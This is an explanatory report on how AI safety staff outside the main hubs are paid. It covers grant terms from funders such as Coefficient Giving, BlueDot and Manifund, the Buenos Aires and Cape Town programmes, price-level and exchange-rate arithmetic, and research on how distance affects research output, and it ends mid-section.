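# Pay for AI safety staff in lower-cost countries: what grants buy and how salaries are set

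## Who employs AI safety staff outside the hubs, and how their pay is decided

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Some of its staff do technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Others work on policy, and many run the courses, fellowships and local groups that bring newcomers into the field. Philanthropy pays for much of this work outside the AI companies. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by a small grant platform, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving in the area at $409 million, compared with $60 million for the next largest donor, Longview Philanthropy.

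Employers and funders cluster in a few places known as hubs, chiefly the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Their pull is still strong. BlueDot Impact, a British training organisation that also makes grants, moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, and all 15 posts that the OpenAI Foundation was advertising that November were in the same city. For people far from the hubs, in cities such as Buenos Aires, Cape Town or Bangalore, a funder's size can matter less than whether it reads unsolicited applications. Six of the 13 funders that Manifund tabulates take general applications. By the bulletin's rough estimates, those six will give about $142 million in 2026, some 8% of the total for all 13. Coefficient is not one of the six, but it runs open calls for particular kinds of work, including training programmes and local groups.

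### Three routes to a pay packet

In the most familiar arrangement, a funder makes a grant to a local group, which hires someone, pays their salary under local law and accounts to the funder for the money. This works only if the group can legally employ people and the grant can be spent on salaries.

When someone works remotely for an organisation in another country, the employer sets the pay under its own policy, and a donor to that employer sees the post as one line in a larger budget, if at all. An employer with no local office usually either hires the person as a contractor, who handles their own tax and insurance, or pays a local firm to act as the legal employer. Such jobs can pay very well. In late 2026, the corporation behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large AI safety donor, was advertising remote engineering posts at $250,000 to $350,000 a year, with two to four weeks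 a year in the Bay Area.

Then there are stipends, fixed payments to a fellow or independent researcher who is not an employee and usually gets no benefits. BAISH's *Our Programs*, from the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, describes one: the AISAR scholarship pays advanced students $600 a month, plus a computing budget, for 20 hours of research a week over six months. That comes to about $7 an hour. In Cape Town, the three-month *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* offered early-career researchers $3,000 a month along with private accommodation, workday meals and travel support. Doubled to a 40-hour week, the Buenos Aires rate would be $1,200 a month, so the Cape Town stipend is two and a half times as large before the free housing. The fellows are at different career stages and the cities have different prices, but the organisers and their backers also made different choices. (In Cape Town the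 backers included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.)

A person can also apply for a stipend without joining a programme. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* makes grants to individuals as well as organisations, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* run from $20,000 to $200,000. The applicant submits a simple budget, and BlueDot agrees an amount "around your plan and needs". BlueDot says the money is neither a salary nor a contract for services, and a grantee who gets a full-time job returns any unspent money. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, so researchers living there cannot receive these grants.

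In other cases the funder proposes the figure. Open Philanthropy ran a fellowship for people who organise university groups. Its published full-time baseline started at $5,500 to $7,000 a month in the United States and £4,000 to £5,000 in the United Kingdom, with up to 25% more for technical expertise. For other countries, Open Philanthropy said only that it would set stipends by cost of living "and other location-specific factors", so organisers there could not tell even roughly what to expect before applying.

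### One grant, from application to pay packet

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) is a local group founded in 2024 (the city is not a hub in the sense above). It describes itself as the largest AI safety community in Latin America. By mid-2026 it had more than 250 people in its WhatsApp community, had run eight cohorts of BlueDot courses, and held monthly events that usually drew 50 to 80 people. It did this with 16 volunteers, who each had limited hours. Its grants covered day-to-day spending, but their terms ruled out salaries, so it paid a part-time operations lead and some community managers with money its directors had donated.

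BAISH could not use its grants to employ its directors, who got some of their income from stipends and outside jobs instead. According to BAISH's *Our Team*, Eitan Sprejer is a full-time researcher supported by an AISAR scholarship and a fellowship at Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety research sprints, and Luca De Leo does part-time operations for a YouTube channel about AI.

BAISH does not name the funder whose contract barred salaries. It lists three earlier sources: $12,500 from Coefficient's fund for university group organisers, $6,000 from the Pathfinder programme of Kairos, a nonprofit that supports student groups, and $15,000 from BlueDot for in-person courses. The programmes' published terms offer some clues. According to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, a group with no legal entity of its own gets its expense money on a spending-capped card, through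 a fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that holds funds for a project). Such a card can pay for food and room hire but is unsuited to paying salaries. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects* describes an earlier version of its small grants, which reimbursed approved costs and typically did not fund "Compensation for your time on the project". Those grants were mostly between £50 and £1,000, well below what BAISH received, so BAISH's grant may have had other terms. BlueDot has since loosened the rule, and its grants now go up to $20,000 and can cover a person's time and living costs, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*.

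Open Philanthropy's fellowship did pay organisers, but it treated their stipends and the group's expenses as separate requests, and Kairos kept a similar division. A group that has won only expense money can therefore look funded and still be unable to hire. In Britain, Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub Operating Costs* recommended £164,884, about $210,000 at the time, for a local group in Cambridge, and that grant does cover staff salaries. The Argentine money came from a programme for student groups, while the Cambridge money was a grant for operating costs, so the difference does not show a rule against salaries in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is open to individuals and organisations and covers full-time projects, though it refers university groups to a separate programme.

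Small expense grants may also miss what such groups most need. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* reports 179 applicants and spending of $104 per participant, and concludes that the constraint was organiser time rather than talent or money. BAISH similarly names seniority and time commitment as its own limits. But ruling out money seems too strong, because groups pay for organiser time through salaries, and both groups lacked money they could spend on people.

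Manifund lists a July 2026 request from BAISH for "funding for paying salaries" among the projects in the launch round of grantmaking.ai, a new funding platform within Manifund. BAISH itself proposed the rate of $3,000 a month for each full-time senior post. Applicants on Manifund normally propose their own figures. According to Manifund, the applicant writes a public proposal, chooses the minimum sum and the deadline, and signs a grant agreement, and Manifund pays out if donors together offer the minimum in time. Donors choose whether to fund the request, but no step in this process has them set the monthly rate. Competition must still influence the rate an applicant proposes, since the grantmaking.ai round funded 33 of 581 applications, at an average of about $30,300.

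BAISH lists $27,000 from that round as funding, which is exactly the smaller of the two budgets it proposed. But it also says its funding so far cannot pay salaries, so the $27,000 may be the amount it requested rather than money it has received.

Donors use a platform like this partly for legal reasons. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that many of the best small grants go to recipients that are not registered US charities, such as independent researchers and very young organisations. Without the platform, a donor who wanted to support one of them from a donor-advised fund (an account for money already committed to charity) would have to wait for the recipient to find a fiscal sponsor.

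Every recipient of a Manifund grant signs its *Grant Agreement*. A copy from August 2026, for a rural women's organisation in Cameroon, shows the terms for a body outside the United States. It has no pay scale and no cap on salaries. It bars political campaigning and "improper private benefit", a phrase from US charity law that would presumably cover a wildly inflated salary. The recipient needs written consent to make a substantive change to the project and must return any unspent money. Manifund says it has no employment relationship with the people doing the work and leaves the recipient "full discretion and control" over how it uses the grant.

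Under terms like these, the directors in Buenos Aires would write the job contract. If they had $18,000 to fund one post for six months at $3,000 a month, and their preferred candidate insisted on $4,000, they could pay that for four and a half months. The agreement leaves open whether this is a substantive change, so a careful director would ask first. Bank and currency fees also come out of the grant, and Manifund does not top it up if the local tax office takes a share.

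### The same salary, measured six ways

Arguments about pay across borders easily go wrong because the same salary can look generous or stingy depending on the measure. The figures below are invented and describe a single imaginary city that uses the peso.

The market exchange rate is the price at which banks swap one currency for another. If a dollar buys 1,000 pesos, a monthly payment of $2,000 comes to 2 million pesos before fees.

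The price level ratio compares prices in two places after converting them to the same currency at that market rate. A basket of groceries, rent and bus fares that costs $100 in San Francisco costs 40,000 pesos in the imagined city. At the bank's rate that is $40, so the ratio is 0.4.

Purchasing power parity expresses the same comparison as an exchange rate, the one at which a sum of money would buy the same basket in both countries. Here it is 40,000 pesos to $100, or 400 pesos to the dollar. Dividing it by the market rate gives the price level ratio again:

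400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4

The 2 million pesos therefore buy what $5,000 would buy in San Francisco (2,000,000 ÷ 400). This advantage can shrink quickly. If local prices rise by a quarter and the exchange rate doesn't change, the basket costs $50, the ratio rises to 0.5, and the same $2,000 buys only what $4,000 would in San Francisco.

Cost of living is what a given standard of life costs in a place, while cost of labour is what employers there pay for a given kind of work. People often treat them as the same. Suppose a modest life costs $3,000 a month in San Francisco and $1,200 in the imagined city, or 40% as much. An office manager might earn $6,000 in San Francisco and $1,200 in the city, or 20% as much. A machine learning engineer whom foreign firms will hire remotely might earn $15,000 and $9,000, or 60% as much. An employer who set both salaries at 40% of the San Francisco figure would pay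 the office manager $2,400, double the local rate, and lose the engineer by offering only $6,000.

Gross pay is the salary in the contract, and net pay is what the worker keeps after tax and social contributions. If deductions are 20%, a gross salary of $3,000 is $2,400 net. Funders sometimes choose the net amount first, then add enough to cover the tax. Open Philanthropy wanted its full-time fellows in the United States to have $10,000 a year after tax for health insurance, so it added $4,050 to cover the tax on the payment, which implies a tax rate of about 29%.

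Full employment cost is everything the employer spends on a post: salary, employer taxes, benefits, payroll fees, equipment and office. On a gross salary of $3,000 a month, employer taxes and benefits might add $750, payroll fees $100, and a desk and laptop $150, for a total of $4,000. A $24,000 grant would then pay for six months of work, although it would cover eight months of salary alone. The worker would take home $2,400 of each $4,000 spent. BAISH does not specify whether its $3,000 a month is gross pay or full employment cost.

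### What the parties disagree about

A donor wants the most research, or the most trained newcomers, per dollar, so it naturally looks at the full cost of employing someone. If the work is equally good, a post that costs $4,000 a month in one city looks like an easy choice over one that costs $15,000 in another. The employee wants fair pay, but can judge fairness against the rent, what friends in the same city earn, or the salary of a colleague in London who does the same job. A salary can seem fair by the first two comparisons and unfair by the third. The employer has to fill the post and keep it filled, which makes the cost of labour hard to ignore.

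These aims are sometimes compatible, since a salary well above local norms may still be cheap for the donor and may keep a good researcher for years. They conflict when the researcher could earn several times as much working remotely for someone else, or when two people on one team compare payslips. In response, some employers pay the local market rate, some adjust a common scale for living costs or personal need, and others pay the same everywhere.

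## What a grant buys in Prague, Nairobi, Buenos Aires and Bangalore

A dollar buys more in all four cities than in San Francisco. How much more depends on which prices one compares and how much of its money a project spends at local prices.

### Prices in the four cities

National statistics are the most reliable starting point. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates each country's output per person both in dollars at the market exchange rate and at purchasing power parity. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the price level ratio. Argentina's figures for 2026 are $16,021 and $32,899, so its ratio is 0.49.

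Price figures for single cities mostly come from Numbeo, a website whose users report local prices. Numbeo scores each city relative to New York, which is 100. Croatia Week's list of the 2026 Numbeo ranking has San Francisco as the tenth most expensive city in the world and London as the fifteenth. Prague is cheaper than Tallinn, which scores 64.8, according to Estonian World's *Life in Tallinn more expensive than Dubai, Rome or Montreal*. For Bangalore, DASL, a library of datasets for teaching statistics, has an older, undated table of what look like Numbeo scores.

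| City | Country's price level ratio, 2024 (US = 1) | Same, 2026 | Output per person, 2026 | City-level figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.00 | 1.00 | $95,212 | Numbeo: 10th dearest city, 2026 |
| London | 0.84 | 0.89 | $61,108 | Numbeo: 15th dearest city, 2026 |
| Prague | 0.56 | 0.62 | $39,614 | Numbeo: below 64.8, 2026 |
| Buenos Aires | 0.46 | 0.49 | $16,021 | One researcher's rent: $500 a month, 2025. Proposed senior AI safety post: $3,000 a month, 2026 |
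| Nairobi | 0.32 | 0.35 | $2,785 | – |
| Bangalore | 0.24 | 0.21 | $2,750 | Apparently Numbeo: 23.2, with rent at 8.6, undated |

The ratios are national averages, and San Francisco is much more expensive than the average American town. If, for illustration, its prices were 20% above the American average, the Argentine ratio measured against San Francisco would be 0.41 instead of 0.49. Kenya's average likewise understates prices in Nairobi, which is more expensive than rural Kenya. A funder considering a grant in Nairobi could ask the applicant for a few rental listings and a recent job offer, which would be better evidence than most indices.

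Indian prices are about a fifth of American ones, while Indian output per person, a crude sign of what people earn, is about a thirty-fifth. This suggests that the gap in pay is much larger than the gap in prices. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* notes that price levels tend to be lower in economies with lower output per person. A large part of the usual explanation is that haircuts, cleaning and bus rides consist mostly of local labour, which is cheap where most people earn little, whereas a laptop costs much the same anywhere. A foreign funder can therefore hire a receptionist in Bangalore cheaply, but not necessarily a machine learning engineer.

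### Where the indices mislead

The price level ratio compares everything an economy produces, including road building, factory machinery and the salaries of civil servants. A research fellow buys little of this directly. The World Bank's guidance, which Our World in Data republishes with the series, recommends the ratio for comparing price levels, accepts it with limitations for comparing living costs, and advises against using it for strict rankings. One reason for caution is that cheap public services lower a country's average price level, but a visiting researcher who pays for a private clinic and a furnished flat benefits little from them.

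Estimates of the ratio also differ. JILPT's *Comparative price levels* (2026), a table of OECD figures compiled by a Japanese labour research institute, implies a British ratio of 0.87 in 2024, close to the 0.84 from the IMF's estimates. For India in 2022, the same table implies 0.29, while the IMF's figures give 0.25. The OECD comparison uses an older series for India than for the United States, which may explain some of the gap. At 0.29, a dollar spent in India buys what $3.50 would buy in America, and at 0.25 it buys what $3.90 would.

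Numbeo's index has the advantage of being about cities, but its headline score describes the spending of a family of four and leaves out rent (NDTV, 2026). The typical fellow is a single person whose largest bill is rent. Orda.kz's *Almaty Ranked More Expensive Than Astana in Global Cost of Living List*, for example, gives Almaty, in Kazakhstan, a score of 38.7 without rent and 28.4 with it, because rents there are only about 16% of New York's. Someone who set a stipend from the headline score would therefore overestimate a tenant's costs in Almaty by more than a third.

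The scores can also change sharply from year to year. Tallinn's rose 23% in a single year, from 52.7 to 64.8, while the number of cities in the index grew from 327 to 479. Estonia's price level ratio, calculated from IMF figures like the ratios above, rose by about 8% between 2024 and 2026. A weaker dollar probably accounts for some of the increase in Numbeo's score, but it's hard to believe the rest was a real change in what people in Tallinn pay.

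The salary figures also depend on who reports them. In the DASL table, Bangalore scores 123 for local purchasing power against New York's 100, which would mean that an average salary buys more in Bangalore than in New York. Yet Indian output per person, even at purchasing power parity, is about 14% of the American figure, and Bangalore is not nearly rich enough compared with the rest of India to explain the difference. The people who report salaries to the site are probably English-speaking technology workers. This bias may help a funder who wants to hire such people, but it makes the figure useless as a guide to ordinary local pay.

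Other indices are built for foreigners on company postings, whose shopping typically includes imported food, an international school and a flat in an expensive district. Liang and Kishore (2026), in *Is There a Global Affordability Crisis?*, separated expatriates from ordinary residents across 103 cities, using prices from Numbeo and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm. They found cost-of-living rankings relatively stable for both groups, though a city can keep its place in both rankings while one group pays far more than the other. The Asia Competitiveness Institute in Singapore, which published their paper, also separates the two groups in its *2025 Annual Indices for Expatriates and Ordinary Residents on Cost of Living*. The right basket of goods depends on the person. The Cape Town fellowship took people from South Africa, Sudan, China, Brazil and Switzerland, according to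 the Cooperative AI Foundation. A South African with a flat and family nearby faces different prices from a Swiss visitor on a three-month stay.

None of these price comparisons include income tax, so two cities that look equally cheap can require different salaries. Suppose two researchers in such cities each need $1,500 a month to live on. If one loses 10% of gross pay to tax and contributions and the other loses 35%, the funder has to pay about $1,670 a month for the first and $2,310 for the second.

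### How far a budget stretches

Suppose a project would cost $100,000 in the United States. It spends a share *s* of that on things with local prices, such as rent, food and most salaries. The remainder goes on cloud computing, flights and conference tickets, which cost about the same wherever the project is. If *p* is the price level ratio, the same project in a cheaper country costs

$100,000 × (*s* × *p* + 1 − *s*)

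and each dollar therefore does the work of

1 ÷ (*s* × *p* + 1 − *s*)

dollars. With *s* at 0.7 and *p* at 0.4, the $70,000 of local spending shrinks to $28,000, the other $30,000 doesn't change, and the bill is $58,000. The multiplier is about 1.7. A donor who looked only at prices would have expected 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5.

The part of the budget that stays at world prices limits the gain. Even if everything local were free, the money for a project with *s* at 0.7 could buy only 3.3 times as much. The disagreement over India's ratio therefore matters less than it seemed to, because the multiplier is 2.2 at a ratio of 0.21 and still 2.0 at 0.29. How a project spends its money matters more, as the multipliers for the 2026 ratios show.

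| City | 30% local spending (compute-heavy research) | 70% local spending | 100% local spending (salaries only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Prague | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Buenos Aires | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Nairobi | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Bangalore | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 |

A team that trains large models would save almost nothing by moving to Prague, but a group in Bangalore that spends its whole budget on local staff and space could in principle do nearly five times as much work as a group with the same budget in a higher-cost country.

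One questionable assumption in the formula is that flights and equipment cost the same everywhere. Teams far from the hubs often pay more for them. BAISH, the Buenos Aires group, supported part of a 16-person Argentine delegation to a conference in London in May 2026, which a group in Cambridge could reach by train. If flights and equipment cost a distant project 20% more, the multiplier in the example falls from 1.7 to about 1.6.

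The other assumption is that salaries follow local prices, but employers have to pay the market rate for labour. Suppose the same $100,000 project includes, at American prices, $50,000 for an engineer's salary and $20,000 for other local items. If the engineer can command 60% of American pay and the other items sell at 40% of American prices, they cost $30,000 and $8,000. Compute and travel still cost $30,000, so the total is $68,000 and the multiplier drops to about 1.5.

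There is also a trap in applying the formula to real budgets. The share *s* belongs to the American version of the project. Once the project has moved, its local items have become cheaper and take up a smaller part of the bill: in the first example $28,000 out of $58,000, or 48%. Someone who starts from the budget of a group in a cheaper country should call the local share *t* and use

*t* ÷ *p* + 1 − *t*

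which gives 0.48 ÷ 0.4 + 0.52, or 1.7 again. Putting the 48% into the original formula instead would give 1.4.

### Four budgets

BAISH's smaller budget, $27,000 for salaries alone, covers a full-time community lead and a half-time operations lead for six months, at a full-time rate of $3,000 a month. A larger budget of $45,000 adds someone to lead its planned work on AI governance. If the staff spend their pay in Buenos Aires, $3,000 buys what about $6,200 would in the United States at the 2026 ratio, and the full $27,000 buys what about $55,000 would.

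BAISH's figure of $3,000 a month is close to what a funder would get by adjusting the American rate for local prices. Open Philanthropy's American baseline for university organisers, multiplied by 0.49 to make that adjustment, is roughly $2,700 to $3,400 a month. BAISH may well have arrived at its figure some other way.

BAISH's senior pay of $3,000 a month would cover one frugal person's costs in Buenos Aires twice over before tax, judging by a 2025 grant request. Another researcher in the city, between jobs, asked donors for two months of living costs while applying for posts and preparing a research proposal. The monthly budget was $500 for rent, $500 for groceries, internet and other basics, and $500 for variable expenses. This was a stopgap budget with no separate lines for tax, health insurance or a pension, and few people would plan to raise children on it. The researcher also added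 a $1,000 buffer to the $3,000 for two months of living costs, an unusually large margin for such a short grant.

The Cape Town fellowship is harder to compare because 46% of its budget went directly to the fellows as stipends. AI Safety South Africa, which ran it, put the full cost at around $20,500 per fellow for three months. Accommodation, meals, research managers' salaries, the office, a retreat, memorabilia and general overheads took another 33%, nearly all of it presumably spent at South African prices. Travel took 5% and compute 2%. The remaining 14% covered a reserve and the fiscal sponsor's fee.

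South Africa's price level ratio for 2026, from the same IMF estimates, is 0.45. If the stipends count as local spending, *t* is 0.79 and the multiplier is about 1.9, so an equivalent programme at average American prices would have cost about $40,000 a fellow. If the stipends count as world-priced, because many fellows came from abroad and would take some of the money home, *t* is only 0.33, the multiplier is 1.4 and the American equivalent is less than $29,000. Which treatment is right depends on what the programme would have paid fellows elsewhere. If it would have offered the same $3,000 a month in London, it saves nothing on stipends by moving to Cape Town.

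The 2% of the budget spent on compute also understates how much the research used, because the cloud company Lambda donated computing power. A funder repeating the programme without such a donor would have to buy that compute at world prices, which would lower the multiplier.

The Bogotá hackathon is at the small end, at $104 for each of its 33 participants. Food, the house, furniture hire and travel within Colombia made up about 85% of the $3,430 total. The remainder was $329 for AI tools and $177 for LinkedIn advertisements. Colombia's ratio in 2026 is also about 0.45, which gives a multiplier of 2.0 and an American equivalent of about $210 a participant. Local costs make up a larger share of this budget than of any other, apart from those that consist only of pay or living costs. But it leaves out the largest local cost, the organiser's work, which was unpaid. Paying someone at BAISH's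 rate to work half-time through the six weeks of preparation would have added about $2,100, bringing the total to $167 a participant. The budget also excludes the prizes, judging and platform, which Apart Research covered centrally.

### When the grant is in dollars and the rent is not

These sums all use prices at one point in time. A grant runs for months after the applicant writes the budget, and exchange rates and local prices can change over those months.

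Suppose a director asks in January for $3,000 a month to pay one employee. A dollar buys 1,000 pesos, so the salary is worth 3 million pesos. The money arrives in April and the last payday is in September. By then local prices are 15% higher, so the same standard of living costs 3.45 million pesos a month.

What happens next depends on the exchange rate. If a dollar now buys 1,150 pesos, the $3,000 still comes to 3.45 million and the employee has lost nothing. If it still buys 1,000, the employee needs $3,450 and gets $3,000. In general, the cost of local life in dollars changes by this factor:

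(1 + local inflation) ÷ (1 + rise in pesos per dollar)

Someone with a dollar income loses local buying power only when local prices rise faster than the local currency falls against the dollar. If the currency strengthens, their income buys less even when inflation is low.

In Argentina, prices measured in dollars rose by about 70% during 2024. Consumer prices in pesos rose by 211.4% in 2023 and 117.8% in 2024, according to official statistics in *Argentina*, a country profile from the Catalan trade agency ACCIÓ. The official exchange rate rose by only 28% in 2024, from about 808 pesos to the dollar at the end of 2023 to about 1,032 a year later. A basket that cost $1,000 (808,000 pesos) at the start of 2024 therefore cost about 1.76 million pesos, or $1,705, by the end of the year. A salary of $3,000 then bought what $1,760 had bought a year before.

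The starting point exaggerates the trend, because the government had more than halved the official value of the peso in December 2023, which made Argentina briefly very cheap for anyone with dollars. Many people also changed money at parallel rates, so what a grantee received depended on how the transfer came in. The average price level ratio barely changed between 2023 (0.47) and 2024 (0.46), but dollar prices changed so much during 2024 that a budget written in January would have been badly wrong by December.

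Change has been slower since then. Inflation had dropped to 44.7% a year by May 2025, according to the OECD. In April 2025 the IMF (2025) approved a loan programme of about $20 billion, which included a move towards a more flexible exchange rate, and by 2026 the IMF described the peso as floating within a widening band. The price level ratio was still 0.46 in 2025 and rises to 0.49 in the 2026 estimates, about 6% above its 2024 level. Because the ratio is relative to American prices, which were also rising, Argentine prices in dollars rose by more than that. If American prices rose by 5% over the two years, Argentine prices in dollars rose by about 12%. The buying power of dollar grants could now move either way, since a weaker peso would make them go further again.

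Over the same two years, the ratio changed more in several calmer economies than it did in Argentina. It rose by 11% in the Czech Republic, 9% in Kenya and 22% in Colombia. In India it fell by 12%, so a dollar grant bought more there in 2026 than in 2024. The Bogotá organiser converted the hackathon's costs at 3,500 pesos to the dollar, which gave $104 a participant. At 4,000, the same peso bills and dollar subscriptions would have come to about $93.

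Who carries this risk depends on how the contract sets the salary. The employee carries it if the salary is in dollars, but if the salary is in pesos and rises with local prices, the employer carries it and may run out of money before the grant ends. In the case of the Cape Town programme, South African prices rose by nearly 10% relative to American ones between 2025, when the organisers were raising money, and 2026, when the fellowship ran. The organisers spent 33% of the budget locally themselves, so the rise used about 3% of the total budget, well within their 6% reserve. They would have needed about 8% if they had also promised to protect the value of the stipends, but these were in dollars, so the fellows absorbed the difference.

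Funders and employers have a few ways to deal with the problem, and they suit different places.

When a grant is budgeted in local currency, the funder bears the exchange-rate risk, because it promises a sum in koruna or shillings and sends however many dollars that takes. This works well where inflation is low. In Argentina in 2024 it would have badly hurt the employee, because a fixed peso salary would have lost more than half its value within the year.

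A reserve is simpler, and it works when the grant is in dollars. Its size should depend on the local share of the budget. If 80% of the spending is local and local prices might rise by 10% in dollars, the reserve has to be 8% of the total budget. That would have been roughly enough for the two-year changes in Prague and Nairobi, but no reserve a donor would accept could have covered the change in Argentina in 2024.

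Where prices are that unstable, the better remedy is indexation, a rule that adjusts the salary at set intervals. The employer could apply the factor above every quarter, using the official consumer price index and the exchange rate the bank actually gave. In the January example, the September salary would become $3,450. The rule needs a cap so that the grant cannot run out unnoticed, and the parties should decide in advance whether dollar pay also falls when the peso falls. Someone must also be able to top up the grant. Manifund, for example, does not top up its grants, so an applicant there would have to include both the rule and a reserve in the original budget.

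A large funder can bear the risk of losing purchasing power better than anyone it pays. Between 2024 and 2026, a donor with grants in both Prague and Bangalore would have lost purchasing power in Prague but gained it in Bangalore, while an employee in Prague only lost it.

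## Whether cheaper staff means cheaper research

The budget multiplier measures how much staff time, rent and equipment a dollar buys, but donors want research. A researcher who costs half as much and gets half as much done saves them nothing.

In trade, arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Cost-of-living arbitrage applies the idea to work that has the same value wherever people do it. A method for catching a deceptive AI model is as useful from Nairobi as from London, so a donor should pay for it wherever it costs least. The gain is real only if

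cost in the cheaper place ÷ output there < cost in a hub ÷ output in a hub

where cost means the full employment cost, or the stipend and overheads for someone who is not an employee.

A funder can try to reduce staff costs in two ways. It can hire people who already live somewhere cheaper, which saves money because local employers pay less, or it can help people leave expensive cities. Someone who moves from London to Belgrade spends less on rent and groceries but could still go back and earn a London salary. The funder saves only if the researcher accepts a smaller stipend; otherwise the researcher keeps the difference.

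Either way, the argument depends on several premises. Equally able people must be available and accept less money. Distance from a hub must not reduce their output, and supervising them must not use up something scarcer than money. The saving must also last. The argument can still hold if these premises are slightly false, so it helps to know how far off they can be.

### How much output a funder can afford to lose

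Suppose the full cost of employing a researcher is $150,000 a year in a hub and $90,000 elsewhere. A budget of $900,000 then pays for six researchers in the hub or ten elsewhere. If each of the ten produces 60% as much as a hub researcher, the two groups produce the same amount of research for the same money. Hiring elsewhere therefore makes research cheaper only if each researcher's output is less than 40% below that of a hub researcher.

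That is a large margin, but the calculation assumes that ten adequate people can replace six better ones. They can for some research, such as running a large set of tests on a model, but finding a new line of research may depend on one person having the right idea. In online debates, people who favour hubs similarly argue that frugality can at most save someone all of their expenses, while a better environment might multiply what they achieve. The arithmetic is right, but they would still need to show that moving to San Francisco has such a large effect.

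### Able people and their other offers

In an online discussion of AI safety funding, one participant claimed that $150,000 a year could hire three top professors from East European universities full-time, and that they would be happy with the deal. Another replied that an offer has to compete with other offers, not with the cost of living. A salary of $150,000 buys a very comfortable life around Dallas, where housing costs between a fifth and a third of what it does in the Bay Area, but people with the right skills can find jobs that pay a lot more.

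The first participant answered that people in Eastern Europe usually can't find such jobs, and that AI safety work has other attractions, including remote work and a better culture than at most universities. The two may have had different people in mind. A mathematics professor who wants to stay near family and would otherwise earn a local university salary might well accept $50,000, but a machine learning engineer whom American firms would hire remotely probably wouldn't. Some people would also take a pay cut because they believe in the cause or value their independence, though the sceptic thought it unwise to base a funding strategy on that.

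A third view in the same discussion was that any top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would get it immediately, but that such people don't apply. If so, funders would gain more from finding these professors and explaining the field to them than from seeking lower salaries. The person who had proposed hiring them partly agreed, saying that many potential researchers in Eastern Europe know little about the field's problems or its salaries.

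The Bogotá hackathon is a small piece of evidence on ability. It was one of 17 sites in a contest across Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, which drew 216 scored submissions. Six of Bogotá's 11 submissions finished in the top fifth, where chance would have put about two, and three finished in the top 5%. Most of the participants had never done AI safety research before, but they were probably unusually keen, since fewer than a fifth of applicants took part. Other sites did less well. New Delhi, for example, had only two of its 21 projects in the top fifth. The contest also had no comparison group in London or San Francisco. It shows that there are promising newcomers in Bogotá, but not that a funder could find experienced researchers there.

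### What distance does to research

The strongest evidence on distance comes from studies of inventors and academic scientists, not from AI safety. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tracked 109,846 inventors over time and found that they produced more and better patents after moving to a city with a large cluster of others in their field. In computer science, the ten largest clusters hold 69% of American inventors.

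Moretti followed the same people over time, so big clusters attracting better inventors can't alone explain the result. But people who move often get a better job too, which makes the city's effect hard to separate from the job's. The result also may not carry over to AI safety, because patents reward commercial inventions, while safety researchers often publish their methods for anyone to use. And we can infer little about Nairobi from a comparison of American cities, since a researcher there may have neither a large cluster nor easy access to visas for conferences.

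Still, if the finding means that inventors make their neighbours more productive, someone who leaves London may also reduce the output of the colleagues who stay, a loss that a relocation budget would miss.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, studied teams instead of cities. They compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. Their main measure was a disruption score. For each paper, they counted later papers that cite it but none of its references (*i*), later papers that cite both (*j*), and later papers that cite only the references (*k*). The score is

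(*i* − *j*) ÷ (*i* + *j* + *k*)

A positive score suggests that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point. Teams in a single city had positive scores on 28% of their papers, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 km apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55%.

Most of this gap disappeared in comparisons of each author's own work, adjusted for field, period, team size and several other differences. The figures for papers were then 20.4% and 19.5%, a relative fall of about 4%. For a funder who cared only about a positive score, that loss would be about a tenth of the 40% in the break-even example. Even the unadjusted gap, a relative fall of 21%, would leave a saving. Papers by distant teams also received more citations on average.

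Distance had a larger effect on who came up with the ideas. Lin and colleagues collected the statements of who did what in 89,575 papers from four journals. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time in teams that shared a city, but 51% of the time in remote teams. Their chance of performing the experiments barely changed.

Junior researchers seem to lose the most from remote collaboration. When two co-authors had similar citation counts, they conceived the research together about a third of the time, whether or not they shared a city. When one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other, the share fell to 23% in remote teams but hardly changed in same-city teams. A beginner in Buenos Aires with a supervisor in Berkeley might therefore run many experiments but rarely help choose the research question.

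The remote penalty applies to someone in Bangalore whose teammates are all in San Francisco. Four colleagues who share an office in Bangalore count as a single-city team in this data, so the penalty does not apply to them, even though they are far from a hub. They may miss the benefits of a large cluster that Moretti describes, but they can still plan research together in person. The data includes papers only up to 2020, so most predate today's habits of remote work.

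People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, give mixed accounts of living outside its hubs. One person who had worked in Oxford and London suspected that their impact fell a lot after they moved home to Melbourne, partly because it was harder to schedule meetings and have chance conversations. A resident of Sheffield, a cheaper English city, thought people overrate being in a hub after the first few months. Many of their friends in hubs went to two events a month or fewer and often barely talked to anyone in shared offices. Both people had chosen where to live, and neither could know how the other choice would have turned out.

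### When mentors are scarce

New researchers need someone to help them choose problems and spot bad experiments. One participant in the funding discussion noted that such mentors are scarce, so funding someone who can work alone costs much less overall than funding someone who needs oversight. That favours funding the professors over beginners, even if the beginners accept lower pay.

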